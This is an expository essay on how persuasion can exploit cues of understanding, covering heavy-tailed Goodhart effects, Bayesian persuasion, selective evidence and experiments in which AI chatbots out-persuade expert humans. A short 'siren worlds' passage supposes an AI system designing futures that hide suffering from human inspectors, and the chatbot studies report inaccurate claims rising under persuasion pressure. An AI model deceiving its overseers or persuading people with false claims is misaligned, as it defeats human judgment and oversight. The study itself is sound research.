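With these made-up numbers, the true case takes the lead at the fourth check and keeps it. This depends on checks being more likely to put people off a false case than a true one. If they are equally likely to put people off either, the false case stays ahead however many checks people make. That danger is presumably greater for claims about what is valuable than for claims about what cures a disease.

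### Knowing when to stop

The people in the table all make a fixed number of checks, but real readers choose when to stop. Nguyen thinks they do this partly by feel. They take confusion as a sign that they need to think more, and clarity as a sign that they have thought enough for now. By clarity he means the feeling that usually comes with understanding, not understanding itself. He calls this habit a *thought-terminating heuristic*, a heuristic being a rule of thumb that gives up some accuracy to save time.

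The habit is reasonable, since nobody can look into everything and things people understand do tend to feel clear. But it can be exploited, because a false case that feels clear both convinces people and leads them to stop checking sooner. In the table, a false case that satisfied people after two checks would never lose its lead. Its maker only needs to hide the flaws that readers would find before they felt satisfied. Nguyen compares this to a Potemkin village, where the house fronts have to be good enough that nobody tries to go in.

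The simplest way to make something feel clear is to make it easy to take in. Psychologists call this ease *fluency*. Nguyen cites research showing that people are more likely to believe a statement if it is in a more legible font or if they have met it before. Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach worked out that relying on fluency helps people judge what is true when they meet more true statements than false ones, and helps more as the proportion of true ones rises. By the same reasoning, it stops helping if somebody fills the environment with fluent falsehoods.

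Few people would settle an important question because of a font, and Nguyen thinks a skilled manipulator would imitate understanding itself. When people come to understand a subject, they feel scattered facts fall into place, and they can then sort new cases easily, see connections, and explain things to others. A conspiracy theory can provide all of this. Once believers accept that a hidden group controls events, they can explain almost any piece of news in seconds and easily pass the explanation on. A film-maker who believes the Earth is flat told CNN that the belief made life and the universe feel "more manageable".

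Some belief systems also include an answer to their critics. Nguyen cites an example from research on the American radio host Rush Limbaugh. If a host tells listeners that the liberal media will accuse him of making things up, his prediction comes true when the accusation arrives, which gives them a reason to trust him more. Nguyen adds that explaining the criticism away so easily gives listeners the feeling of understanding again. Such an exploit would be particularly durable, because the criticism that ought to weaken it also triggers the cue that supports it.

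This can happen without anyone intending it. Nguyen once worked at a university where each department had to report yearly scores for its students on official learning outcomes such as Critical Thinking and Moral Reflection. The scores fed automatically into departmental totals, which then became evidence that the university was living up to its core values. He could see at once how his own class supported the whole. The system made it easy to produce justifications that everyone in the institution would accept, so people had little reason to ask whether the scores measured a good education. The university presumably only wanted data that was easy to add up.

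Nguyen presents the idea that clarity tells people when to stop thinking as a supposition that would explain a range of findings, and says it needs more testing. In a later address, *Hostile Epistemology*, he makes a more general argument that doesn't depend on clarity. A being with limited time has to decide what not to investigate before investigating it, so it needs some quick sign that a subject isn't worth more thought. Any quick sign will sometimes be wrong, and whoever can produce it on demand can make people stop looking. This seems hard to deny, but it doesn't tell us how closely the sign tracks whether a subject deserves more thought, or how hard it is to find arguments that exploit the mismatch.

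A defender of the long reflection could also object that Nguyen is writing about busy people. His stated subject is everyday practical reasoning, not what communities of scientists or philosophers do over generations. The philosopher J. D. Trout has argued that scientists should mostly ignore the feeling of understanding and ask whether their theories make good predictions. Nguyen thinks this may be the right ideal for long projects, but that it doesn't help someone who has to decide how to vote.

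But removing the hurry doesn't remove the problem, for two reasons that Nguyen also discusses. The first is that the long reflection is for questions of value, which often lack an independent check. If a theory of bridge-building is wrong, bridges fall down, but a community can be wrong about morality without any such obvious failure. This also makes Shah's point that explicit reasoning has worked well in new environments less reassuring, since many of its clearest successes are in subjects where failures are hard to miss.

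The second is that nobody checks a long argument alone. Nguyen's wife, a chemist who specialises in one method of analysing organic compounds, relies on statistical software that she could not check herself. The case for human-caused climate change draws on physics, chemistry, geology, statistics and computer modelling, and no single person can follow all of it. Each specialist trusts the others, and outsiders decide whom to trust by signs such as a degree from a well-known university, which people can fake. Involving more people adds checks, but it also adds places where someone accepts a step because its source looks trustworthy.

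### Insight on demand

Experimenters have tried to produce artificially one part of the feeling of understanding, the "aha" moment when a solution arrives suddenly and feels certain. This feeling is normally a good sign. According to *The Aha! Glow* (2026), people's solutions to anagrams, picture puzzles and magic tricks are more likely to be correct when they come with a feeling of insight than when people work them out step by step. Some psychologists therefore describe insight as a shortcut, the *Eureka heuristic*, that people use to decide which of their own ideas to trust.

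*Eliciting false insights with semantic priming* (2022) describes two experiments that triggered this shortcut at the wrong time. The experimenters first got people thinking about a set of related words, then showed them anagrams that looked like another word from the same set but had a different solution. People often came up with the wrong word and felt the "aha" anyway. This only happened when the anagram both fitted what was already on people's minds and looked like the wrong word.

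The feeling was weaker for false insights than for true ones, as earlier research had also found. So the strength of an insight is some evidence that it is true, and a person who trusted only the strongest ones would make fewer mistakes. This may not hold when someone is trying to make a false insight feel as strong as possible, because the experimenters only needed false insights that were reliable enough to study.

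A feeling of insight can also make an unrelated claim seem truer. In *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (2022), people judged statements of general beliefs about the world, some of which came with an anagram to solve. They rated a statement as truer if they had just tried to solve its anagram, truer still if they had succeeded, and truest if the solution had come with an "aha". Solving an anagram is no evidence for a worldview, so the statements became more persuasive without becoming better supported. The experimenters found the same pattern when they repeated the study.

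The evidence that the "aha" itself was responsible is weaker. The experimenters could control who got an anagram but not who felt an insight, and a statement that already fits a person's beliefs may be easier to unscramble and to agree with. A further experiment varied the timing to test whether the insight had an effect only when it came at the same moment as the statement. The results pointed that way, but the difference between the timings was not statistically significant.

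Arguments in a popular philosophy book could work this way. The author sets a puzzle, lets the reader struggle a little, and then supplies an idea that solves it. The reader's pleasure at the solution may be deserved, but some of it could attach to the larger view the author is defending, which the puzzle did nothing to support. The anagram studies can't show how long such an effect lasts, because people gave their ratings straight away. A few minutes of thought might remove it, especially if the reader asks what the puzzle has to do with the conclusion.

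### Refusing to be convinced

People who can't tell good arguments from bad ones in some field could refuse to be persuaded by arguments in it. Alexander defends this policy in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, whose books rewrite ancient history, and found him obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so obviously right that he couldn't believe he had been taken in. Then he read the replies to the rebuttals and felt silly for having doubted Velikovsky. This went on for several more rounds.

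Reading other cranks got him out of this. Checking further hadn't, because at each stage the latest thing he had read seemed decisive. The other cranks were nearly as convincing as Velikovsky, and their theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. So several of the theories he found convincing had to be false, and his feeling of being convinced was useless in this field. He decided to believe the professors of archaeology and to ignore arguments against them, however good they sounded.

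This test is widely useful because it doesn't require an independent check on any single argument. Someone who doesn't know which of five incompatible moral theories is right can still notice that each seemed unanswerable while they were reading it.

Alexander says that ignoring the arguments is the correct response in terms of probability, and the reasoning is short. A person who finds an argument convincing should revise their odds like this:

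new odds = old odds × P(convincing | sound) / P(convincing | unsound)

Suppose somebody gives a conclusion a 10% chance, then finds an argument for it convincing. How much their confidence should change depends on how often they find true arguments convincing, divided by how often they find false ones convincing. If they are as good a judge as Trouche's volunteers were of logic problems, that ratio is about 1.7, and their confidence should rise to about 16%. In ancient history, Alexander found false arguments just as convincing as true ones, so his ratio is 1 and he should stay at 10%. If somebody has been selecting arguments for their persuasive force alone, the ratio could fall below 1. At one half, a convincing argument should lower the person's confidence to about 5%.

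Nguyen reaches a similar conclusion by analogy with food. He became suspicious of snacks that taste a little too good, because a company has probably tuned them to make him eat more. He suggests being equally wary of an idea that is effortless, flattering and explains everything. This wariness should lead people to investigate further, whereas under Alexander's policy they wouldn't. But any such rule also relies on a cue, and persuaders can learn to avoid triggering it. Nguyen used to avoid bottles of spirits with beautiful labels, on the theory that the best distillers don't spend their money on designers. He realised that if enough drinkers did the same, companies would start designing plain labels, and he suspects some already have. A persuader could likewise leave an argument slightly unpolished or concede a minor objection.

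Alexander's policy has a similar weakness. Most people who follow it refuse to believe anything that sounds weird, instead of working out how reliable they are in each field, and what sounds weird depends on whom they grew up with. Alexander points out that in some circles the weird belief is that astrology doesn't work. He avoided this by relying on the reputation of professors, which is a better cue but will still mislead him whenever the professors are wrong.

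He is nonetheless glad that most people are like this. He thinks nearly everyone, nearly all of the time, would be wrong to act on an argument just because they can't refute it. A doctor who ignores an exciting new study until others have repeated it will miss a few real discoveries but avoid many more false ones. He speculates that engineers are over-represented among terrorists partly because clever people who have rarely lost an argument never learn to distrust convincing ones.

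In reply to the essay, a law student who had been researching the history of eugenics described a related case. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation, and the student found the supporters' legal and scientific arguments very convincing. Pierce Butler, the only dissenter, gave no reasons, so we can't tell whether he saw the flaw or just wasn't the sort of person to be moved by such arguments. His vote was right either way, but one case chosen for its outcome is weak evidence of how often stubborn people are right.

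A society can discover that it is wrong about something basic only if somebody in it is open to unpopular arguments. Alexander thinks the people who never learn to distrust arguments are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but are also the only ones who can find such errors and make others take them seriously. For an individual, it may be sensible to leave that job to someone else. But if everyone did so, the population would keep whatever values it started with, however long it reflected, and would be hard to tell from one that had examined its values and found them sound.

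## How does searching for the most persuasive argument change what persuades?

How much a convincing argument should move someone depends partly on how many other arguments its author discarded. A persuader who tests a thousand candidates and keeps the most persuasive one will probably end up with a better argument than someone who uses the first that comes to mind, but it will probably also look better than it is. A simple model shows which of these two effects is likely to be larger.

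### The best of many candidates

The model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Each candidate argument has some merit, v, and the listener misjudges it by some amount, b, because it looks better or worse than it is. Call b the *cue error*. The argument's persuasive force is then

s = v + b

Among the arguments that somebody might write for a true conclusion, v and b are independent and normally distributed with an average of zero. The variance of v is 1 and the variance of b is σ², so a small σ means the listener is a good judge. A panel of listeners who make different mistakes would in effect have a smaller σ, though it would still make any mistakes they all share.

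The persuader writes n candidates and keeps the one with the most force. Since v and b are normal, so is their sum, and the expected force of the winner is

√(1 + σ²) × m(n)

where m(n) is the average size of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 3.24 for 1,000 and 4.86 for a million. Returns diminish quickly, since searching 100,000 times as widely only triples the force.

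If σ is 0.5, the most persuasive of 1,000 arguments has a force of 3.62. On average, 1/(1 + σ²) of an argument's force is merit, here four-fifths, so the winner has a merit of 2.90 and a cue error of 0.72. Although the persuader selected only for force, the search found an argument with far more merit than the average candidate.

A false conclusion does worse. It can have some good arguments, but in the extreme case where none has any merit, the score of the best of 1,000 comes entirely from cue error and reaches only σ × m(n), or 1.62. The table shows, for 1,000 candidates on each side, that the truth advantage shrinks as the listener's judgment gets worse.

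| Spread of cue error (σ) | Force of the best argument for the truth | Its merit | Force of the best argument for the falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 2 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 6.48 |

The falsehood can also come out ahead if its side searches much harder. With σ at 0.5, a million candidates for the falsehood produce a winner with a force of 2.43, while ten for the truth produce one with a force of 1.72. About 2,000 candidates for the falsehood would be enough to match those ten. But if the honest side tries 1,000 candidates, the falsehood needs more than two trillion to match them. In this model, then, a lopsided search is dangerous mainly when the honest side has hardly searched.

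The model also assumes that cue errors have the same spread for both sides' arguments, which Nguyen's point about clarity gives some reason to doubt. With equal numbers of candidate arguments, the falsehood wins once the spread of its cue errors (σ) exceeds 1.12, a little more than twice the honest side's 0.5.

### When a few errors are enormous

The normal distribution makes large errors extremely rare. With σ at 0.5, only about one argument in 3.5 million has a cue error above 2.5. A moderately good argument with a little luck is therefore much more common than a worthless one with a huge amount of luck, so most of the winner's force comes from merit. Supernormal stimuli give some reason to doubt that cue errors follow this distribution. A gull chick responds weakly to most painted sticks but strongly to one with three white rings.

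Statisticians call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and Thomas studied how heavy tails affect a search in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people aim at it. As in the set-up above, their score is the sum of an error and the thing people actually want. If both parts have equally heavy tails, each of the highest scores comes almost entirely from one part or the other, with each equally likely. If the error has the heavier tail, searching a little still improves the highest-scoring candidate, but searching harder makes it worse. In the limit, it is on average no better than a candidate picked at random.

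Suppose the cue errors keep a standard deviation of 0.5 but follow a heavy-tailed curve, Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. About one argument in 72 now has an error larger than 1.5 in either direction, compared with one in 370 under the bell curve. Someone who had seen only a few dozen arguments might well miss the difference, but the best of a million candidates would look very different under the two curves.

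| Cue errors | Typical force of the best of a million | Its merit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Heavy-tailed | 34 | 0.1 |

In the heavy-tailed case, the winning argument is an exploit, and the advantage of being true has almost disappeared, because the most persuasive of a million arguments for a falsehood would also have a force of about 34. When both sides search widely, each side's chance of having the most persuasive argument is roughly its share of all the candidates, so a side with ten times as many candidates as the other wins about ten times in eleven.

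One reader of the post objected to the word "catastrophic", since ending up no better off than without a search isn't very bad. The objection is fair when the search is for a useful object, but a very persuasive argument with no merit still convinces its listener.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved several of these results and then looked for heavy tails in practice. They studied *reward models*, programs that learn from people's ratings to predict which answers people will like. Developers use these programs to train chatbots. They scored 30,000 strings of random word fragments and 16,000 passages written by a language model. Most of the scores roughly followed a bell curve, though one set was ambiguous. They also searched for strings that one reward model would score as highly as possible. The search raised the score from an average of 0.33 for ordinary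 passages to 2.24, a small gain for text that a language model would almost never write.

This is mildly reassuring, but the two programs were only rough stand-ins for people, and neither was large. The sampling and the search could also both have missed a rare exploit. Kwa and colleagues note that heavy tails are common elsewhere and could appear in future reward models. Errors can't be unlimited, because even the most gullible listener can't become more than certain. The important question is how much more persuasive a message can be than the best honest argument. Experiments in which AI systems search for persuasive messages test this more directly.

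The result of a search may also depend on how cue error varies with merit, not only on the tail. A comment on the original post gives an example without heavy tails. Suppose listeners judge very good and very bad arguments perfectly and misjudge only the middling ones, whose merit lies between −1 and 1, by errors with a standard deviation of 2. A wide enough search will then always pick an overrated middling argument. The commenter guessed that the winner's merit would fall to the average of 0, but it would settle at 1, the top of the middling range. If listeners misjudged all arguments equally badly, the winner's merit would keep rising as the search widened. So improving people's judgment of only the best arguments can make the outcome of a search worse.

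Another reader thought it implausible that merit and error are independent, but for a different reason. An expert's opinion of a proposal is usually a good guide to its quality, but it might be no guide at all if the proposal contained extremely clever manipulation. On this view, the errors a search finds are unlike the small ones people make every day, so measuring everyday errors reveals little about the errors found by search.

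### Searching less

Writers on AI safety discuss a related problem using the idea of *siren worlds*. People ask an AI system to design possible futures, then inspect them and choose the one they like best. A malicious system could design a future that delights the inspectors while hiding terrible suffering in details they will never reach. If such futures are possible, anyone who searches widely enough and chooses whatever looks best might also land on one without any malice involved. Even without hidden horrors, the winner is likely to be a future suited to impressing inspectors, and there is little reason to expect a truly good future to be like that.

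One suggested remedy is to stop searching at the first argument that seems good enough. Suppose that one argument in 100 is sound and convincing enough to accept, while one in a million is an exploit that is more persuasive than everything else. Someone who takes the most persuasive of a million candidates has a 63% chance of getting an exploit, compared with about one in 10,000 for someone who takes the first acceptable one.

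If errors are in fact normally distributed, stopping the search early yields arguments with less merit. In the first model, the best of ten arguments has an expected merit of 1.38, compared with 2.90 for the best of 1,000. Only the person running the search can choose to stop early, and a persuader who wants to win has no reason to. Someone who asks a machine for the best case for a conclusion may not know how many versions were searched.

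### Steering a rational judge

A persuader can steer even a listener who makes no mistakes. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a hypothetical court trial.

Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and both the judge and the prosecutor know this rate. The judge wants to reach as many correct verdicts as possible, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He can choose how to investigate, such as which tests to order and which witnesses to call, but the law requires him to report the full result. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works and why he chose it.

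If the prosecutor ran a perfect investigation, the judge would convict only the 30 guilty defendants. He can get 60 convictions with an investigation that gives a positive result for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A positive result then means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough for her to convict.

| Investigation | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
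|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Perfect | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Prosecutor's best | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The judge convicts 60 people while knowing that only 30 of them are guilty. Although she has reasoned perfectly, she is right no more often than if she had heard no evidence.

The positive result raises the probability of guilt from 30% to 50%, exactly as it should, so it is not an exploit. The prosecutor exploits the gap between what the judge believes and how sure she has to be before she acts. His power is limited because a rational judge's beliefs must average out to the one she started with (60% of cases at 50% and 40% of cases at zero make 30%). The share of convictions therefore can't exceed her starting belief divided by the belief at which she convicts. If she required 90% confidence, he could get at most 33 convictions per 100 defendants. A society considering an irreversible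 step could protect itself in the same way, by requiring the case for it to seem much stronger than the case against.

Wu and Ye's *Competition in Persuasion* reports a laboratory version of the game in which volunteers playing the prosecutor did use a noisy signal and those playing the judge followed it.

### Reading evidence that someone selected

The prosecutor could not hide his results, but most persuaders can. The essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* gives the example of a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. Everything he says must be true, but he can leave things out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, and that boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty boxes to have one.

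The buyer should ask how likely the arguer was to make this speech if the box were empty. Suppose there are ten possible signs, each present on 60% of boxes with diamonds and 40% of empty ones, and the buyer starts at even odds. The arguer mentions four signs. Each multiplies the odds of a diamond by 1.5, so a buyer who counts only those four reaches 84%. But a buyer who knows that there are ten signs, and that the arguer would have mentioned any others that were present, can infer that six are missing. Each missing sign divides the odds by 1.5, so hearing the arguer's four true and relevant facts should lower this buyer's estimate from 50% to 31%.

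If every buyer assumed the worst about whatever sellers left out, sellers would have a reason to disclose nearly everything, but in practice people aren't suspicious enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), volunteers played a game in which one player could disclose private information or keep quiet. Those players revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many of the others were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. People weighing an argument about what is valuable may never get the kind of feedback that buyers get when they open a box.

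Suppose instead that the listener knows the persuader has shown the best of k pieces of evidence, and knows k. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, compared this with seeing one piece picked at random, in a model where every piece reflects the same underlying truth plus its own random noise. Whether selection helps or harms the listener depends on how the noise is distributed. With normal noise, the best of many pieces is more informative than a random one. The largest of 1,000 standard normal errors is nearly always close to 3.24, so the listener can subtract 3.24 and be left with a typical error of about 0.35, instead of 1. Exponential noise has a heavier tail, and selection harms the listener because the typical error left after subtracting the expected largest error is about 1.28, instead of 1.

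The heavy-tailed errors in the earlier example are much harder to correct for. The largest of a million errors falls between 27 and 45 only half the time, so the listener has no reliable amount to subtract. Even a listener who knows exactly how hard the persuader searched learns almost nothing about the argument's merit.

Listeners rarely know how hard a persuader searched. In *Strategic Costly Sample Selection*, Lauermann and Wolinsky (2025) analyse a sender who pays a small cost for each piece of evidence, shows only the best one and keeps the number secret. If the sender doesn't know whether the claim is true, the listener can still learn something. A sender who knows the claim is false may search harder to match the evidence a true claim would have produced. Matching it is easier when the most impressive evidence is only slightly more common for true claims, so the sender searches more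 aggressively and the listener learns less. Under certain conditions, the listener can still learn something even when each piece of evidence costs very little. But the model assumes that the listener has worked out the sender's whole strategy, which an ordinary reader of arguments has not.

### When opponents bring out the truth

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined when a listener can rely on a persuader's opponents to supply verifiable information that he leaves out. A sophisticated listener who knows enough about the subject and what the persuader wants may not need competing persuaders, because she will draw the right conclusion from his silence. If she is naive or poorly informed, competition is not enough in general, but it can make up for her weaknesses if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. According to Gentzkow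 and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, the crucial condition is that, whatever the truth is, somebody who knows it must want it known.

Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, reached an even more optimistic result for an idealised civil trial. Their jury starts out biased and treats each side's selected evidence as a random sample, but it still reaches the decision that full information would support, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

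Competition alone doesn't ensure that persuaders inform their audience. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe two drug companies, each of which must decide whether to reveal how well its drug works for each patient. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half of the patients will buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half will buy a drug only if it is more likely than not to work well. If neither company reveals anything, each sells to 25% of patients. If both do, each sells to 34%. If only one does, it sells to 20% and its rival sells to 40%. So each company does better by keeping quiet, whatever the other does, and patients learn nothing about which drug would work for them.

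The outcome changes if each company can also test the other's drug, because each then gains by publishing its rival's results. Gentzkow and Kamenica show that competition reliably does no harm when any one party can reveal as much as all of them could together. For arguments, the equivalent would be critics who can examine the other side's case in full and gain by reporting what they find. In Wu and Ye's laboratory game, two competing senders who took turns revealing information revealed more in total than a single sender. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) reports that when similar rivals each describe their own proposals, each discloses more as their number grows, approaching full disclosure.

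Two assumptions behind these results are hard to satisfy when people argue about ideas. One is that nobody can drown out the others. Gentzkow and Kamenica's listener can process any number of messages without effort, so the worst a sender can do is say nothing useful. A real audience has limited time, and a persuader who can easily produce a million arguments can drown out a good reply without answering it.

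The other is that the listener interprets each piece of evidence correctly. The prosecutor and the drug companies mislead only by choosing what to reveal, and an opponent can correct this by revealing the rest. An exploit has a flaw that the listener can't see, so an opponent has to find the flaw and convince her that it is one. She then has to judge the objection by the same cues that led her to accept the argument.

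## What happens when AI systems are set to find persuasive arguments?

Until recently, a wide search for persuasive arguments would have taken far too much time. Chatbots now produce candidate arguments in seconds, and researchers have tested them on more than 100,000 people. The experiments measure how much more persuasive the search makes arguments, and whether AI systems argue better for true conclusions than for false ones.

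### Training a chatbot to persuade

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a chatbot instructed to change their mind, and rated it again. The researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no conversation. They tested 19 AI models on 707 statements, balanced between left and right. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

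A 200-word message from OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, while a conversation with the same model moved it by about 9. Larger models were more persuasive, but each tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's main training added only about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in the further training OpenAI gave them were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness.

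In one method, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift the listener's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With open models, which anyone can download and modify, this raised the average effect from 7.3 points to about 9.6. It made a small open model at least as persuasive as one of the GPT-4o versions. The large commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average. The researchers suspect that those models write much the same reply each time, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

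Drafting 1,000 replies per turn instead of twelve would roughly double the gain for the open models, to about 4.6 points, if the persuasiveness of replies follows a bell curve and the reward model remains as accurate for unusual replies as for ordinary ones. This is because the best of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies on average about twice as far above the mean as the best of twelve. A gain of that size would be useful to a political campaign but hardly overwhelming. However, a search through twelve replies would almost never find a rare, enormously persuasive one, so these results can't rule out that such replies exist.

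The researchers also gave the chatbots eight sets of instructions. The most effective, which told the chatbot to focus on facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some strategies that psychologists have recommended did worse than the bare instruction, including moral reframing, which means arguing in terms of the listener's moral values. Tailoring the arguments to what the chatbot knew about the person added only about 0.4 points.

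The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness well. Across the eight strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. But the methods that added claims also made them less accurate. Another AI system, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims accurate. For the more persuasive version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when it was instructed to use facts and 78% under the other instructions. Selecting replies with the reward model also lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

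The simple model of search partly predicts this, since selecting arguments for persuasiveness should pick up errors along with merit. But the false claims do not seem to have made the conversations more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one chatbot to invent information, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive. Among conversations with the same total number of claims, those with more false claims were also no more persuasive. Most likely, a chatbot under pressure to produce many factual claims starts to include false ones.

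Finally, they estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. The resulting model would make more than 22 factual claims in a conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

### Champion debaters and canvassers

These experiments had no human persuaders for comparison. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited very good ones for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their experiments covered 18,978 written conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was a person or one of six AI models. Most conversations were about one of ten British policy proposals, and they typically lasted 14 minutes. People again rated their agreement before and after, and the control group chatted with an AI about something other than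 politics.

| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the ten proposals themselves, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held around 10,000 such conversations in their careers. Even so, the most persuasive person had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, four points below the AI average.

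To try to close the gap, the researchers invited 43 of the debaters back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and see what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Afterwards, they wrote slightly longer messages and made about 50% more claims. They moved opinion by 9.7 points, the best result for any human group, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and the AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

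Limiting the AI's speed and message length had a much larger effect. It normally wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to messages of about the same length and made it wait as long before replying, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.7 either way.

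Another experiment gave each person a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, let them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, quotes "nearly 3x" from the paper's first version. A pound is a small sum, especially when the experimenters have just provided it, but the result shows that the effect wasn't limited to moving a slider on a screen.

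### Is the number of claims a supernormal cue?

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won because it could deliver more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. When it was slowed to human speed, people's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only about half as much. Across 13 groups of persuaders, human and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in average persuasion.

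Counting only the accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than counting all of them. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion and about the same feeling of having learned something. People whose partner made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to suspect that the partner had lied or made things up.

The number of claims is therefore a good candidate for a supernormal cue. In conversation between people, someone who can produce a dozen relevant facts in a quarter of an hour has probably studied the subject, so a listener has some reason to trust them. No human debater can type 37 facts in that time, just as no goose can lay an egg the size of a football, but an AI can, whether its case is good or bad. Like loudness, the number of claims can keep growing. The response rose roughly with the logarithm of that number, so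 each extra claim added less than the one before.

But an effect can grow with a feature without anyone using that feature as a cue. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations that their data can't separate:

1. Each claim adds a little evidence, and the evidence accumulates.
2. A longer list is more likely to include the one consideration that matters to a particular listener.
3. The listener takes the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong.

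In the first case, listeners could be reasoning fairly well, and their mistake would be to ignore how the facts were selected, like the buyer who hears about the four good signs on the box and doesn't ask about the other six. If an AI could as easily have found 37 facts for the opposite policy, hearing 37 in favour should change a listener's mind very little. In the second, the conversation becomes a small search in which the AI generates the candidates and the listener picks the most persuasive. Only in the third would the number of claims be a supernormal cue in the full sense.

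The researchers also say that long, fast messages may leave people less time to think of objections. Slowing the AI down also changed the length of its messages and the number of its claims, so the experiment can't show which of the three mattered. Another experiment could separate some of these explanations by padding a short case with true but irrelevant facts. The padding should make the case more persuasive if people treat the number of facts as a sign of strength, but not if they weigh each fact.

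After coaching, the debaters made 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies that they went from about three claims to between four and five. The slowed-down AI made about 12 but was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. So the number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness, and a claim from a good debater may be more persuasive than one from an AI.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) gives more reason for doubt. It reports two experiments from late 2025 with 19,145 people and seven AI models, on whether to raise the American minimum wage and whether to let illegal immigrants pay the lower university fees that states charge residents. All seven models persuaded more people than a typical campaign advertisement. On immigration, conversations with the four models in the first experiment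 raised support for the policy by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a video of 30 to 60 seconds. The conversations were much longer than the video, so this compares two ways of campaigning, not arguments of equal length.

Chen and colleagues gave chatbots the fact-heavy instruction that had worked best in 2025, but overall it was no better than simply asking them to persuade. It helped Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok a little but cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20 percentage points to 11. They also had an AI system rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion strategies. Naming sources and giving numbers had no detectable link with persuasion. Suggesting something the person could do, such as phoning a representative, had the strongest link. However, a chatbot may suggest this mostly to people who already seem to agree, in which case the persuasion would have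 caused the suggestion.

The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. Chen and colleagues rated how prominent sources and statistics were instead of counting claims, and a conversation can contain many checkable claims without citing anyone. But the results do disagree directly about the instruction, since its wording was the same. The models were different, and if a cue works only for some persuaders, its effect looks less like a fixed feature of the audience.

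In the second experiment, the chatbots always argued against the person's existing view, and they moved supporters towards opposition and opponents towards support. Somebody who has mostly heard one side might be right to become less sure after hearing the other, so this result doesn't show that half of these people moved away from the truth. To find out whether a true conclusion makes an argument more persuasive, experimenters need people who start with the same view, a conclusion that is clearly true or false, and an AI that argues each side with equal effort.

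### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

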